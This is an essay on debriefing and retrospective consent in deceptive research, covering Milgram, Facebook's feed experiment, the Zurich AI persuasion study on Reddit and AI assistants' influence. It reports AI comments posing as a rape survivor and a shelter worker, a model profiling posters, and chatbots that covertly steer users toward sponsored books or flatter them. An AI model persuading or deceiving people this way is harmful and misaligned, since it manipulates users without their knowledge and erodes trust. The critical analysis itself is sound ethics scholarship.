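Milgram finished his obedience experiments in May 1962 and mailed a questionnaire to the 800 or so people who had taken part. According to Macquarie University, 659 of them (about 82 percent) replied. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* gives the results from his 1974 book. Forty-three percent were very glad to have been in the experiment, 40 percent were glad, and 1.3 percent were sorry or very sorry. People who had gone to 450 volts answered much the same way as those who had refused.

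Even if everyone who didn't reply was sorry they took part, about 68 percent of the participants would still have been glad. The share who were sorry is much less certain. Only about nine people said they were, but the share could be as high as 19 percent if the roughly 140 who never replied felt the same way.

Some participants were glad to have taken part even though the experiment bothered them afterward. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports that 64 percent said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over, so 36 percent had been bothered at least a little. Since only about 17 percent were not glad, at least about 19 percent of those who replied were both bothered and glad. One of them may have been the participant who disliked the idea of giving shocks but had "complete confidence in the instructor".

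Surveys of students had similar results. Gerdes (1979) reported that most of 655 students who had taken part in 15 deceptive experiments did not much mind. Smith and Richardson (1983) found that introductory psychology students who had been in a deceptive experiment rated their experience more highly than students who had not. But Ortmann and Hertwig point out in *The Costs of Deception* (2002) that 20 percent of the students in Smith and Richardson's survey had been in an experiment that left them feeling, for example, humiliated, very angry or very wrongly deceived. Those feelings were correlated with having been in a deceptive experiment.

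Part of the explanation may be that honest psychology experiments are often dull. In Finney's conformity experiment, the deceived participants were less bored than the others, despite their distress. A student who rates the whole experience is partly rating how interesting it was, so a high rating does not show that she found the lie acceptable.

A 1985 experiment by Aitkenhead and Dordoy is better evidence because it compared people who were mildly deceived with people who only role-played the experience. The deceived participants were mostly positive and tolerated the deception, discomfort and inconsiderate treatment. The role-players imagined worse reactions, which supports the earlier suspicion that surrogates overestimate distress. But the deception was far milder than Milgram's, and Ortmann and Hertwig warn against generalising from one to the other.

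### The letter that came with the questionnaire

Milgram sent his questionnaire with a report that explained the deception and why he had thought it necessary. About 600 participants had left believing the shocks were real, and for most of them this report was apparently the first true account. The experiments had run since August 1961, so some people had waited most of a year for it and others only weeks.

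*Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Brannigan, 2013) reviews the findings of Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer who listened to recordings in Milgram's archive and interviewed surviving participants. She found that the original debriefing took about two minutes and allowed no time for questions, and some participants said they had never been debriefed. One participant had spent the night in a cold sweat, afraid of having killed the man in the chair.

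People who have just learned that they didn't hurt anyone have good reason to feel relieved, however the researcher treated them. Milgram's questionnaire could not distinguish this relief from approval.

The report also gave participants a reason to be proud, telling them that their experiments were "the first efforts to understand [obedience] in an objective, scientific manner". In *Happy to have been of service*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied the replies in the archive and concluded that people were happy because Milgram had convinced them that they were contributing to a progressive cause. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were confused and even troubled at first, but content once they understood the scientific benefit.

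Milgram explained this differently. According to Discover, he remarked that the mechanisms that let people perform the act also let them keep justifying it afterward. This may be true of some obedient participants, but those who defied the experimenter had no such act to justify and were about as glad to have taken part. Haslam and colleagues' explanation fits that result better, since Milgram sent the same report to everyone.

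*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes Hollander and Turowetz's analysis of 91 interviews that the actor playing the experimenter conducted straight after the sessions. Fewer than a quarter of the 46 obedient participants mentioned the experiment's importance when explaining why they had gone on, and only six of all 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". If participants had felt from the start that they were serving science, more of them would probably have mentioned it. The comparison is rough, though, because explaining why you obeyed is different from saying whether you are glad you took part.

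Nobody received the questionnaire without the report, so there is no way to measure how much the report raised approval. It would still be wrong to dismiss every answer the report influenced. If a study really taught people something important, that is a fair reason to be glad to have taken part, and a debriefing is supposed to include a justification. But the researcher writes that justification and benefits if participants believe it.

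The road-charge team could avoid this problem by asking for participants' verdicts twice. It would first tell them only what the chatbot did and ask whether they minded, then explain why the research was worth doing and ask again. The difference between the answers would show roughly how much approval depended on that explanation. If the study then found nothing useful, the team would know how many people had approved for a reason that no longer held.

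Perry's interviews show that approval percentages can hide lasting objections. Herb Winer, then an untenured professor at Yale, was "boiling with anger" for days and went to Milgram's office to complain about the pressure to shock a man with a heart condition. Winer came to admire Milgram after hearing the explanation, but never forgave him. In NPR's *Taking A Closer Look At Milgram's Shocking Obedience Study*, Perry recalled that another participant, who had defied the experimenter, told her 50 years later that it was unacceptable not to have heard the truth at the time.

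These stories show that some people had serious and lasting grievances, but not how many did. Brannigan notes that Perry had recordings of only 140 of about 780 sessions. Milgram's university had a psychiatrist meet former participants, but only 32 of the 120 people invited came.

### Later consent as a justification

Some philosophers have given later approval a larger role in justifying paternalism, which means interfering with a person for her own good without her agreement. In "Paternalism" (1972), Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later recognise their wisdom. Rosemary Carter's "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) also bases the justification on the person's own consent, and allows this consent to come after the interference.

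Relying on later approval is attractive because it leaves the final judgement to the person who was interfered with. If a stranger drags a man back from an unsafe bridge, he will probably thank her once he learns that it was unsafe. If he already knew and wanted to cross anyway, he can say so, and then her good intentions count for much less.

Deceptive research fits this pattern only in part. A parent acts for the child, but a researcher misleads a participant mainly to learn something useful to other people. When Milgram's participants said they were glad to have helped science, they were approving of a contribution they had not known they were making. Similarly, if someone gave your money to a charity without asking, you might sincerely approve of the charity and still think they should have asked you first.

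A researcher who wagers on later approval must also take earlier results into account, which a parent rarely has to do. A parent usually waits years to learn the outcome, but a researcher learns it at the first debriefing and then makes the same wager with the next participant. If 10 of the first 100 people object, the researcher can no longer claim to expect that everyone will approve.

### When an influence produces its own approval

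The main objection to relying on later consent is that an influence can change a person so that she approves of it. A sect might trick people into joining and then teach them that the trick was a kindness. Its members may be sincerely grateful, but the sect produced that gratitude. If their gratitude justified the trick, a sect could justify any manipulation by making it thorough enough.

We shouldn't dismiss all approval that the influence helped produce. A woman whose parents made her practise the piano may love music only because of those lessons, yet her gratitude for them still seems to count. So we need some way to distinguish her gratitude from the sect member's approval.

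The pianist can learn everything about how her parents got her to practise, including the bribes and threats, and still have reason to be grateful, but the sect member might stop being grateful if she learned everything about how the sect recruited her and what it hid. Researchers therefore have to debrief participants before asking whether they approve.

Another test is to ask what would have happened if the influence had pushed the other way. Suppose the road-charge team used two persuasive chatbots, one arguing for the charge and one against, and participants in both groups thanked the chatbot for helping them see sense. The two groups would hold opposite views, so their thanks could not be evidence that either view was right. Each chatbot would have made people think well of the view it gave them, and therefore of the chatbot. The extra trust in AI that Costello and colleagues found makes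 this a realistic worry. Gratitude for piano lessons passes the test because it doesn't conflict with someone else's gratitude for chess lessons.

### Having no complaint without having consented

Um argues that a researcher cannot make up for a planned deception afterwards. A planned apology is insincere because it shows that the researcher would do the same again if the science required it. Thanking a participant for something she did not knowingly volunteer for is like a thief thanking his victim. Asking for forgiveness later differs from asking permission first as stealing differs from borrowing. A participant who forgives the researcher does so out of generosity, not because the study was ethically designed.

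Um is right that expected approval isn't permission, but approval can be worth having even when it isn't consent. Suppose someone takes a friend's car without asking, and the friend, after hearing the whole story, says he would have lent it and isn't bothered. He still wasn't asked, but his response is good evidence that he has no grievance. Such evidence matters to someone reviewing a past study, who can't give participants back their chance to refuse but still has to work out whether they have a complaint, what the researchers owe them and whether to allow a similar study.

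A team can also check for participants like Um's person with very low self-respect, who wouldn't complain about anything. It can ask in the questionnaire whether participants would mind something clearly wrong, such as researchers selling their answers without telling them. If someone would accept anything from a researcher, the team can learn very little from her approval of the deception.

People forgive only what they think was wrong, so "I forgive you" implies a grievance even when the person sounds content. Winer shows that someone can also admire a researcher without forgiving him. People with any of these attitudes could have given the same answer when Milgram asked whether they were glad or sorry to have taken part. The road-charge team should ask participants whether it wronged them, and then ask those who say yes whether they forgive it. Only a "no" to the first question is evidence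 that participants have no grievance.

### Approving for reasons that are mistaken

A participant can be sincere and well informed about the study and still be wrong about why she approves. Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses tested for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice a swap and defend a choice they never made. In the original study, as Wu summarises it, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then swapped some of their choices. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring faces they had turned down.

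Wu's participants noticed 9 percent of 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the rejected answer, which wrongly stated that Lucifer was a planet, for being specific and accurate. People's explanations of choices they had not made were as long as explanations of their real choices and took as long to write, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that people know their own reasons.

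These figures probably exaggerate how often people miss changes to choices that matter to them. Few people care much which of two AI responses wins. When researchers reversed people's answers on moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, though some still argued for the opposite of what they had said. In Wu's study, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, even though most did not report them when they happened.

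Swaps can also change what people want. Wu cites one study in which people's manipulated preferences between faces carried over to later choices, and another in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In these cases, people who defended a choice they had never made partly adopted it. A momentary influence thus came close to producing its own approval.

A debriefed participant is better placed than the people in these experiments because she knows about the deception, but she can know what the researcher did without knowing how it affected her. If she says "I don't mind being misled for twenty minutes if it's useful", she is stating her values, and she is the authority on those. If she says "It didn't matter, because I would have supported the charge anyway", she is making a claim about cause and effect that she can't check by looking inward.

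The team can check claims that the conversation had no effect, at least for the group. Suppose people who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved an average of 10 points further towards the charge than people who talked to the neutral one, and 80 percent of them say the conversation made no difference. Either the other 20 percent moved by an average of about 50 points, or a good many of the 80 percent are mistaken. The team should therefore ask people why they don't mind, and show those who think the conversation had no effect what the study found before asking again whether they mind.

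### Costs that fall on other people

Participants can approve of a deception only on their own behalf, but it also affects people who were not in the study. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman warned in 1967 that if deception became widespread, participants might not know the purpose of an experiment but would know "that it is not what the experimenter says it is". Honest researchers would then struggle to get people to believe them.

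Ortmann and Hertwig describe participants' trust as a common good. A researcher who deceives people benefits from the study, but any distrust it creates harms everyone who later recruits them. A participant who is happy with how she was treated may still be suspicious in the next study she joins. Her approval does not account for that harm, because other researchers bear it.

There is fairly good evidence that deceived people become more suspicious of later studies. Krupat and Garonzik questioned 255 psychology students in 1994 and found that a single encounter with deception made them expect it again. In a 1998 experiment, Epley and Huff gave students invented results on a reading test and then told only some of them about the deception. Those who were told expected to be more suspicious of what experimenters told them in future, but did not seem to think psychologists in general were less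 trustworthy or honest.

All of Epley and Huff's students had been deceived, so the suspicion came from the debriefing. The students who remained trusting were mistaken about what had just happened to them. If researchers said nothing in order to avoid suspicion, their profession would be relying on such mistakes and would not really have kept people's trust.

Suspicion also seems to have risen over time. In conformity studies that reported it, about 10 percent of participants were suspicious until the mid-1960s, compared with 40 to 60 percent from 1967 to 1973. Deception became much more common in social psychology over roughly the same period, which fits Kelman's prediction. But American students had many other reasons to distrust authority in those years, so deception may not have caused most of the rise.

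Kelman's larger fear was that deception would damage trust among people who had only heard about it. Ortmann and Hertwig found little evidence for this. Students in one study rated psychologists as less truthful at the end of a semester than at the beginning, but few researchers have looked for effects on behaviour. Ortmann and Hertwig suggest that psychologists may have avoided the problem by recruiting students who have not yet learned much psychology. In a survey of 242 departments with pools of volunteers, 93 percent recruited from introductory courses.

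The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal, though some of it is alarming. When a participant in a 1987 study had a real epileptic seizure, three of the five others present suspected that the researchers had staged it. The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Do the Ends Justify the Means?"* recounts a 1973 shooting on the University of Washington's Seattle campus. Students on their way to class neither helped the victim nor followed the attacker, and some later said they had thought it was a psychology experiment. That may have been an excuse, but they could offer it only because people knew that psychologists staged emergencies.

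A review board could look for these harms by asking participants how far they would believe the next researcher, and comparing their answers with those of people who have not been deceived. It can't learn about the harms by asking participants whether they minded. Even if every participant approves, the board may reasonably reject a study that would greatly damage trust to answer a minor question.

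### When approval should count

Participants' later approval is evidence that they have no grievance only if they know how the influence worked, the influence no longer shapes their answer, they can easily object, and their answer is stable. A team can check each of these conditions, at least roughly.

A person can receive a debriefing without understanding how the influence worked. Milgram's participants, for example, could have filled in the questionnaire without reading his report. The road-charge team should ask each person to describe what the chatbot was trying to do and how. If someone can't, the team should explain again before asking for their verdict.

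It is harder to establish whether the influence is still shaping people's answers. The measurements before and after the debriefing show whether participants' views on the charge have returned to where they would have been, but not whether they now judge the chatbot too kindly. To check that, the team can give the people who talked to the neutral chatbot the same full account of the persuasive one and ask whether it would have been acceptable to use it on them. Suppose 90 percent of the persuaded group approve, but only 75 percent of the neutral group. Some of the gap may exist because the persuaded group knows the experience wasn't so bad, and some because the chatbot made them more favorable toward it. Unless the team can separate the two, it should not rely on the higher figure.

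Participants often keep things from researchers even when they are free to speak. In two experiments Newberry reported in 1973, an accomplice told participants about the study beforehand. When the experimenter asked whether they had heard anything, between about 30 and 80 percent of them lied, depending on the condition. Taylor and Shepperd described participants who, while the experimenter was out of the room, worked out that the study involved deception, and then did not mention it at the debriefing.

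People may be just as reluctant to tell a researcher that they feel mistreated. The Online Ethics Center quotes Thomas Murray, who debriefed participants as a graduate student, as remembering "the queasiness in their smiles, and the uncertainty in their handshakes". Counting complaints would have missed those people. The team should therefore take the same precautions here as in its pilot and on its withdrawal form.

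To test whether answers are stable, the team has to ask the same people again some weeks later, because the average can stay the same even when many individuals change their answers. If 250 of 300 people approve each time, but 25 have switched in each direction, only 225 approved both times. Winer's anger turned into admiration, and someone else who was relieved at a debriefing might become resentful after thinking about it. Stability is worth little unless the other conditions are also met, however, since a false belief can survive the debriefing and remain very stable.

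Applying these conditions can lower the approval rate. Suppose that 285 of the 300 people who talked to the persuasive chatbot answer the question about approval, and 250 of them approve, so the team could report an approval rate of 88 percent. If only 225 of those 250 can describe what the chatbot did, and only 205 of the 225 give the same answer a month later, the team has informed and stable approval from 68 percent of the people it misled. It can't claim approval from the rest, but it shouldn't count them as objectors either, because some of them may not mind.

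## Studies on people who never enrolled: Facebook and Reddit

Milgram's volunteers knew they were in a study, even though he lied to them about it. Online, researchers can change what people read without recruiting anyone. People who don't know they are in a study can't withdraw, and they can approve of it or object to it only if someone tells them about it. Facebook and the University of Zurich each ran such an experiment, and the public judged both before anyone had asked the people in them what they thought.

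### Facebook's week of altered feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the selection of friends' posts that 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They wanted to know whether moods spread through text alone.

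Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time the feed loaded for some users, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10 and 90 percent. For others, it did the same with negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts were still on the friends' pages, and Facebook told nobody anything false, so this was incomplete disclosure.

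The researchers then looked at users' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points compared with the control group, or about one word in a thousand. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in one person. People may also match their friends' tone without sharing their mood. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even tiny effects would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

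The researchers relied for consent on the data use policy that everyone accepts when opening a Facebook account. This falls well short of informed consent, since users were not told what the study was for, how long it would last or how to leave it. Forbes reported that Facebook added "research" to the policy's list of uses only in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

No review board examined the experiment in the usual way. The Common Rule mainly covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, and Facebook was a private company using its own money. Cornell University's board decided that the project fell outside its human research protection programme, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out.

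Nobody debriefed the users either, so most of those who were angry in 2014 did not know whether Facebook had altered their own feed. Even if only 1 percent of the people in the experiment would have objected, that is almost 6,900 people.

### Would people have accepted the same thing untested?

The bioethicist and legal scholar Michelle Meyer was the experiment's best-known defender. In *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), she and five colleagues, writing on behalf of 27 others, warned that a harsh reaction would lead companies to keep their experiments secret. Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected them. Some people worried that friends' good news made users miserable, and others that gloomy posts did. A company that picks one version of the feed without testing it still influences everyone, and it learns less about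 the effects than it would from an experiment.

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer called this inconsistency the "A/B illusion". People object to an experiment comparing A with B, even though they would let someone impose either one on everybody untested. She and her colleagues later tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist and can print it on their badges, hang it on the wall, or try each on a random half of patients. People tended to rate the trial as less appropriate than either policy.

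Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn disagreed. In *Critical Condition* (2020), they found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. On their view, people object to an experiment because they object to one of the versions it includes, so there is no inconsistency to explain. Meyer's group replied with five further studies of 1,955 people, each of whom judged both the policies and the experiment. Many disapproved of experiments whose policies they accepted, so the inconsistency seems to be real, at least for some people and some experiments.

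It does not necessarily explain the anger at Facebook. Hiding friends' good news is a strange thing to do to someone, and users would probably have objected if Facebook had announced it as a policy for everybody. On Mislavsky and colleagues' account, that objection is enough to explain why they disliked the experiment.

Users had not really accepted the ordinary feed either. When Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 paper, 25 did not know that the company filtered their feed, so they could not have endorsed the practice. Meyer is right that the experiment and the untested feed deserve the same standard, but applying it can mean requiring more of the feed.

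Meyer also argued that a review board could have approved the experiment with an alteration of consent. This is plausible because the risk to most users was low and an announcement would have changed how they behaved. But the board would then have had to consider debriefing, and Facebook could have sent all 689,003 people a message at almost no cost.

### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions. They describe the experiment in an anonymous abstract, *Can AI Change Your View*.

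The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. For every post, the system drafted 16 replies, and another model selected one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a delay of at least ten minutes. For the personalised version, a model first estimated the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their past posts and comments.

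| Who wrote the comment | Comments that won a delta | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, given only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, also given the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| People | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. This could have inflated the results if unimpressed posters were more likely to delete their posts. But even if none of the discarded posts would have led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would have been around 6 or 7 percent, about twice the human rate. The human rate covers every direct reply, including careless ones, so it should be easy to beat with the best of 16 drafts. Guessing people's personal traits, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference.

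The abstract does not mention that some accounts used invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces several of the comments. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another "as a Black man" criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. A researcher had reviewed every comment for harmful content, so someone on the team presumably read and approved these. The invented histories also make the results harder to interpret, since the supposed survivor's experience may have persuaded a reader more than the argument did.

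The researchers even misinformed the model that profiled the posters. In instructions quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the model that the users "have provided informed consent," although none had, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

### Advice the researchers could ignore

According to the abstract, the university's ethics committee approved the study. But the university said, as 404 Media reports, that the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university added that such assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

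An American IRB can refuse to let a study covered by the Common Rule go ahead. The University of Zurich committee issues an opinion, which can be positive, negative or positive on certain conditions, according to its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020). Someone checking a study like this should therefore ask to see the opinion and its conditions, because they can learn very little from the word "approved" and a reference number.

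According to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments they had planned to personalised ones without consulting the committee. Under the committee's rules, researchers *should* submit a new application if a change raises ethical concerns.

Under the same rules, research is ethically acceptable only if it follows the APA's code, among other codes, so the committee's standard already called for a debriefing and a chance to withdraw data.

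### How the users found out

In March 2025, the researchers wrote to the moderators, calling the message a "disclosure step" in the approved study. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The CMV Mod Team complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling members about the study in late April. The moderators listed the accounts and left the surviving comments up so that people could read them in context.

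The university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Then Reddit's chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands", and within days the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. This was a little like withdrawing everyone's data, but it was incomplete because Retraction Watch had downloaded the draft before the researchers closed public access, and linked to its copy in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

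The researchers' defence deserves some weight. People on this forum ask strangers to change their minds, so the AI was not pushing arguments on people who didn't want them. Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* reports that the researchers also replied that people who have agreed to an experiment can't show how users behave when they are unaware of persuasion, "just as they would be in the presence of bad actors."

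But the members had asked for arguments from people, under a rule that banned undisclosed AI. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he felt violated. He had joined because the forum seemed a safe and human place to exchange ideas. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, was more worried about the forum itself. In a post quoted by Retraction Watch, she asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Kelman feared this damage to trust, and here it falls on a community that had no part in the research.

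Meyer's argument is a weak defense of the Zurich study, because Facebook was testing a variation on something it already did to all its users, while the forum had expressly forbidden what the Zurich team did.

### A hindsight test that nobody ran

Interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that as a committee member she would have checked for mostly the usual conditions for a deceptive study, including a prompt debriefing and a chance to withdraw data. Because this study took place in a community, she would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school's administration before studying its pupils.

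The Zurich team told the moderators about the experiment but not the posters it had replied to. It had their usernames and had read many of their past comments, so it could easily have written to them. A poster who had awarded a delta to the supposed rape survivor needed to hear that no such person existed. Most posters could learn of the deception only if they happened to see the moderators' announcement, which had no button for deleting their data.

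No one asked the people in the experiment what they thought of it. Retraction Watch counted about 1,500 comments under the announcement, but these came from people who chose to write, and the AI had never replied to most of the forum's members. The comments show that many people objected strongly, but not what share of the people in the experiment did. The researchers, who had posted AI comments for four months, could not say either.

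The missing debriefing is the clearest failure, but a debriefing alone would not have made the study acceptable, because the posters would still have had no warning and the committee had not reviewed the design the team used.

### What a surrogate sample could have foreseen

A very small survey would probably have been enough, because a handful of people can reveal that objections are common, although showing that they are rare takes a large sample. If a fifth of the forum's members would object, there is only about a 1 percent chance that none of 20 randomly chosen surrogates would. The team could have recruited people from similar debating forums to avoid alerting the members of this one.

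Surrogates' answers would have depended largely on how the study was described to them. The researchers told the moderators that they had tested AI "in an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold." Surrogates who read that might well have approved. They would probably have answered differently if told that an AI would read their old comments, guess their ethnicity and politics, and perhaps pose as a rape survivor to win the argument.

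Hurst admits that, as a committee member, she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. But the Zurich team could have found out simply by running its system on old posts, without publishing anything, and reading the drafts. OpenAI had already used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. The team could then have shown surrogates the most troubling drafts, and either banned invented identities or abandoned the study.

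Surrogates would have been less useful for predicting the harm to the forum, because each can speak only for herself. For that, the team needed to ask the moderators. They say they would have refused, though one told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. A study that can proceed only if nobody has the chance to refuse is the kind that most needs permission, so it would be a poor defense to say that asking would have made this one impossible.

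### What the university changed

In April 2025 the University of Zurich promised a stricter review process and said that the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The university's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), which researchers use to decide whether they need a review, now includes a question on whether the research might conflict with the norms of a platform or group that participants belong to. According to the notes, this often requires working with the community's representatives. Researchers may still depart from local rules if they carefully weigh the ethical implications and justify the departure.

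The question appears to be new. It is not in the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), which is probably an earlier English version of the same form. But under the 2022 form, researchers who answered yes to any of the main questions had to apply for review, while the 2026 form only recommends it.

The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance for applicants, requires researchers to explain any deception immediately after collecting the data. If they collected the data covertly, they must also get participants' written consent before using it. These rules may predate the Reddit experiment. If the team had followed them, every poster could have decided whether the researchers used their data.

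Even under this guidance, the switch to personalised arguments might escape review again. Researchers can still apply for a group of studies before settling the details, and they need a new review only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes". A team planning a covert AI experiment would already have answered yes to the questions about deception and missing consent. It could then start guessing people's ethnicity and politics without changing any answer, because the checklist covers sensitive information that researchers ask participants to disclose, but not information that they infer.

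### Debriefing thousands of people

Jonathan Zong and J. Nathan Matias designed a way to debrief people whom researchers have never met. They proposed it in *Automated Debriefing* (2018) and developed it into a system called Bartleby. The system sends each person studied a message with a link. When they sign in with the account that was studied, they see an explanation of the research and the data the researchers hold about them. They can then remove their data and say what they think of the study.

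For the Zurich experiment, such a page could have shown each poster the AI's comment, stated which personal details were invented, and listed the traits the model inferred. This would be far more specific than a general notice that some comments came from AI, and Greenspan and Loftus's memory experiment shows how much specificity matters. Some people might be upset to read a stranger's guesses about their ethnicity and politics. But the researchers created that problem when they made the guesses, and hiding them would give the posters an incomplete account.

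Automation makes it easy to contact people, but the main difficulty is that people ignore messages from strangers, especially ones that tell them to click a link and sign in. Suppose the team had written to all 478 posters, 120 had opened the page, and 12 of those had removed their data. The team could report that 10 percent of informed participants opted out. It could also report 2.5 percent by counting everyone who never opened the page as willing to leave their data in, but that would be misleading. If everyone who didn't open it would have opted out, the true figure would be 77 percent.

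A team can narrow that range by sending reminders through different channels and trying harder to reach a small random sample of the people who did not respond. It also has to decide what to do with the data of people who never reply. Under the Zurich guidance on covert data collection, it could keep only the data of people who agreed in writing, at most 108 of the 478. That protects people who never saw the message, but it limits the results to posters who were willing to help after learning the truth, and those posters may have been easier to persuade.

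Platforms can reach people more easily than outside researchers can. In January 2018, Twitter began emailing Americans who had followed or interacted with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. It first counted 677,775 people and later raised the figure to about 1.4 million. But Twitter had already suspended the accounts, so recipients could no longer look up the posts that might have influenced them. The moderators of r/changemyview handled this better by leaving the AI's comments in place.

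Leaving the comments up also helps people no mailing list would include. The Zurich team measured the comments' effect only on the person who started each discussion, though anyone could read them. A correction attached to each AI comment would reach people who came back to the discussion, but not those who read the comment once and never returned.

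## Applying the procedure to an AI assistant's influence

Unlike the posters on r/changemyview, people who use an AI assistant have chosen to talk to an AI, and its developer can usually contact them. Most of the research procedure therefore applies to assistants, with some substitutions.

| In a deceptive study | For an assistant's influence |
|---|---|
| The researcher describes the deception in a protocol | The developer describes the influence, based on what the assistant does |
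| An IRB reviews the protocol | People outside the company review the description and can say no |
| A surrogate sample hears the whole design | A sample of users reads the description and some real conversations |
| The researcher debriefs participants | The developer shows users what the assistant did in their own conversation |
| Nothing, because the session is over | Users make the decision again |
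| Participants can withdraw their data | Users can delete the conversation, and the company gives up what it gained |

### Describing the influence and having outsiders review it

Researchers know what their deception is because they designed it, but developers often don't know how their assistant influences people, since much of its behaviour comes from training and nobody specified it beforehand. For example, Cheng (2026) found that AI models asked for personal advice affirm the user's actions 49 percent more often than people do, and it is unlikely that any developer planned this.

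Even when a company instructs an assistant to influence users, the assistant may do something slightly different. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had chatbots help people choose an e-book. One book in five was sponsored, and some of the chatbots had instructions to make that book more attractive than the others. These chatbots praised the sponsored book, but they also attached caveats to the other books or gave them perfunctory descriptions. The caveats and perfunctory descriptions were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose the sponsored book, although the experiment did not vary them separately. A developer who described the influence from the instructions alone would probably have missed them.

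The description should therefore come from reading conversations. It should cover what the assistant does, when it does it, which way this pushes people and who gains. For example, "When someone asks for a book, the assistant writes about 67 more words on the one a publisher has paid for, and warns people off the rest" is specific enough for someone to object to, while "The assistant gives personalised shopping advice" is too vague.

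Usually no law requires a review board to look at an ordinary product, so the developer has to find reviewers itself. The developer's written rules may already forbid influence that users would object to if they knew about it, but a company that profits from an influence is badly placed to judge whether users would object. The reviewers need the assistant's instructions, a set of conversations they have picked at random, and the power to stop the behaviour, which the Zurich committee lacked because it could only give advice.

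Reviewers should also be stricter than an IRB about hidden influence. An IRB can allow deception when openness would ruin a study, but a company selling books has no study to protect. If its assistant can influence people only as long as they don't know about it, that is a reason to reject the influence. Disclosure may not make the assistant much less persuasive. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot whose sponsored books carried a label persuaded nearly as many people as one that kept the sponsorship secret.

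Asking people beforehand is easier for a developer than for a researcher, because a developer can draw a random sample of its actual users. The formula for the objection rate assumes such a sample, which researchers rarely have. The users should read the description along with several real conversations, including the most troubling ones the reviewers found. As with any surrogate sample, the developer should ask them whether they would mind and whether they would have refused.

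### Disclosing the influence and letting people decide again

The developer debriefs each user with a message about their own conversation. A general notice that "our assistant may promote partners' products" would be as vague as the debriefings that failed in the memory experiments. The developer has the transcript, so it can highlight the sentences that steered the user and show what the assistant left out.

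Even a good debriefing message may not remove the influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people in which biased writing suggestions shifted their opinions on issues such as fracking and the death penalty. Neither warning participants beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards stopped the shift. The developer therefore has to measure the influence that remains after debriefing, as a research team would.

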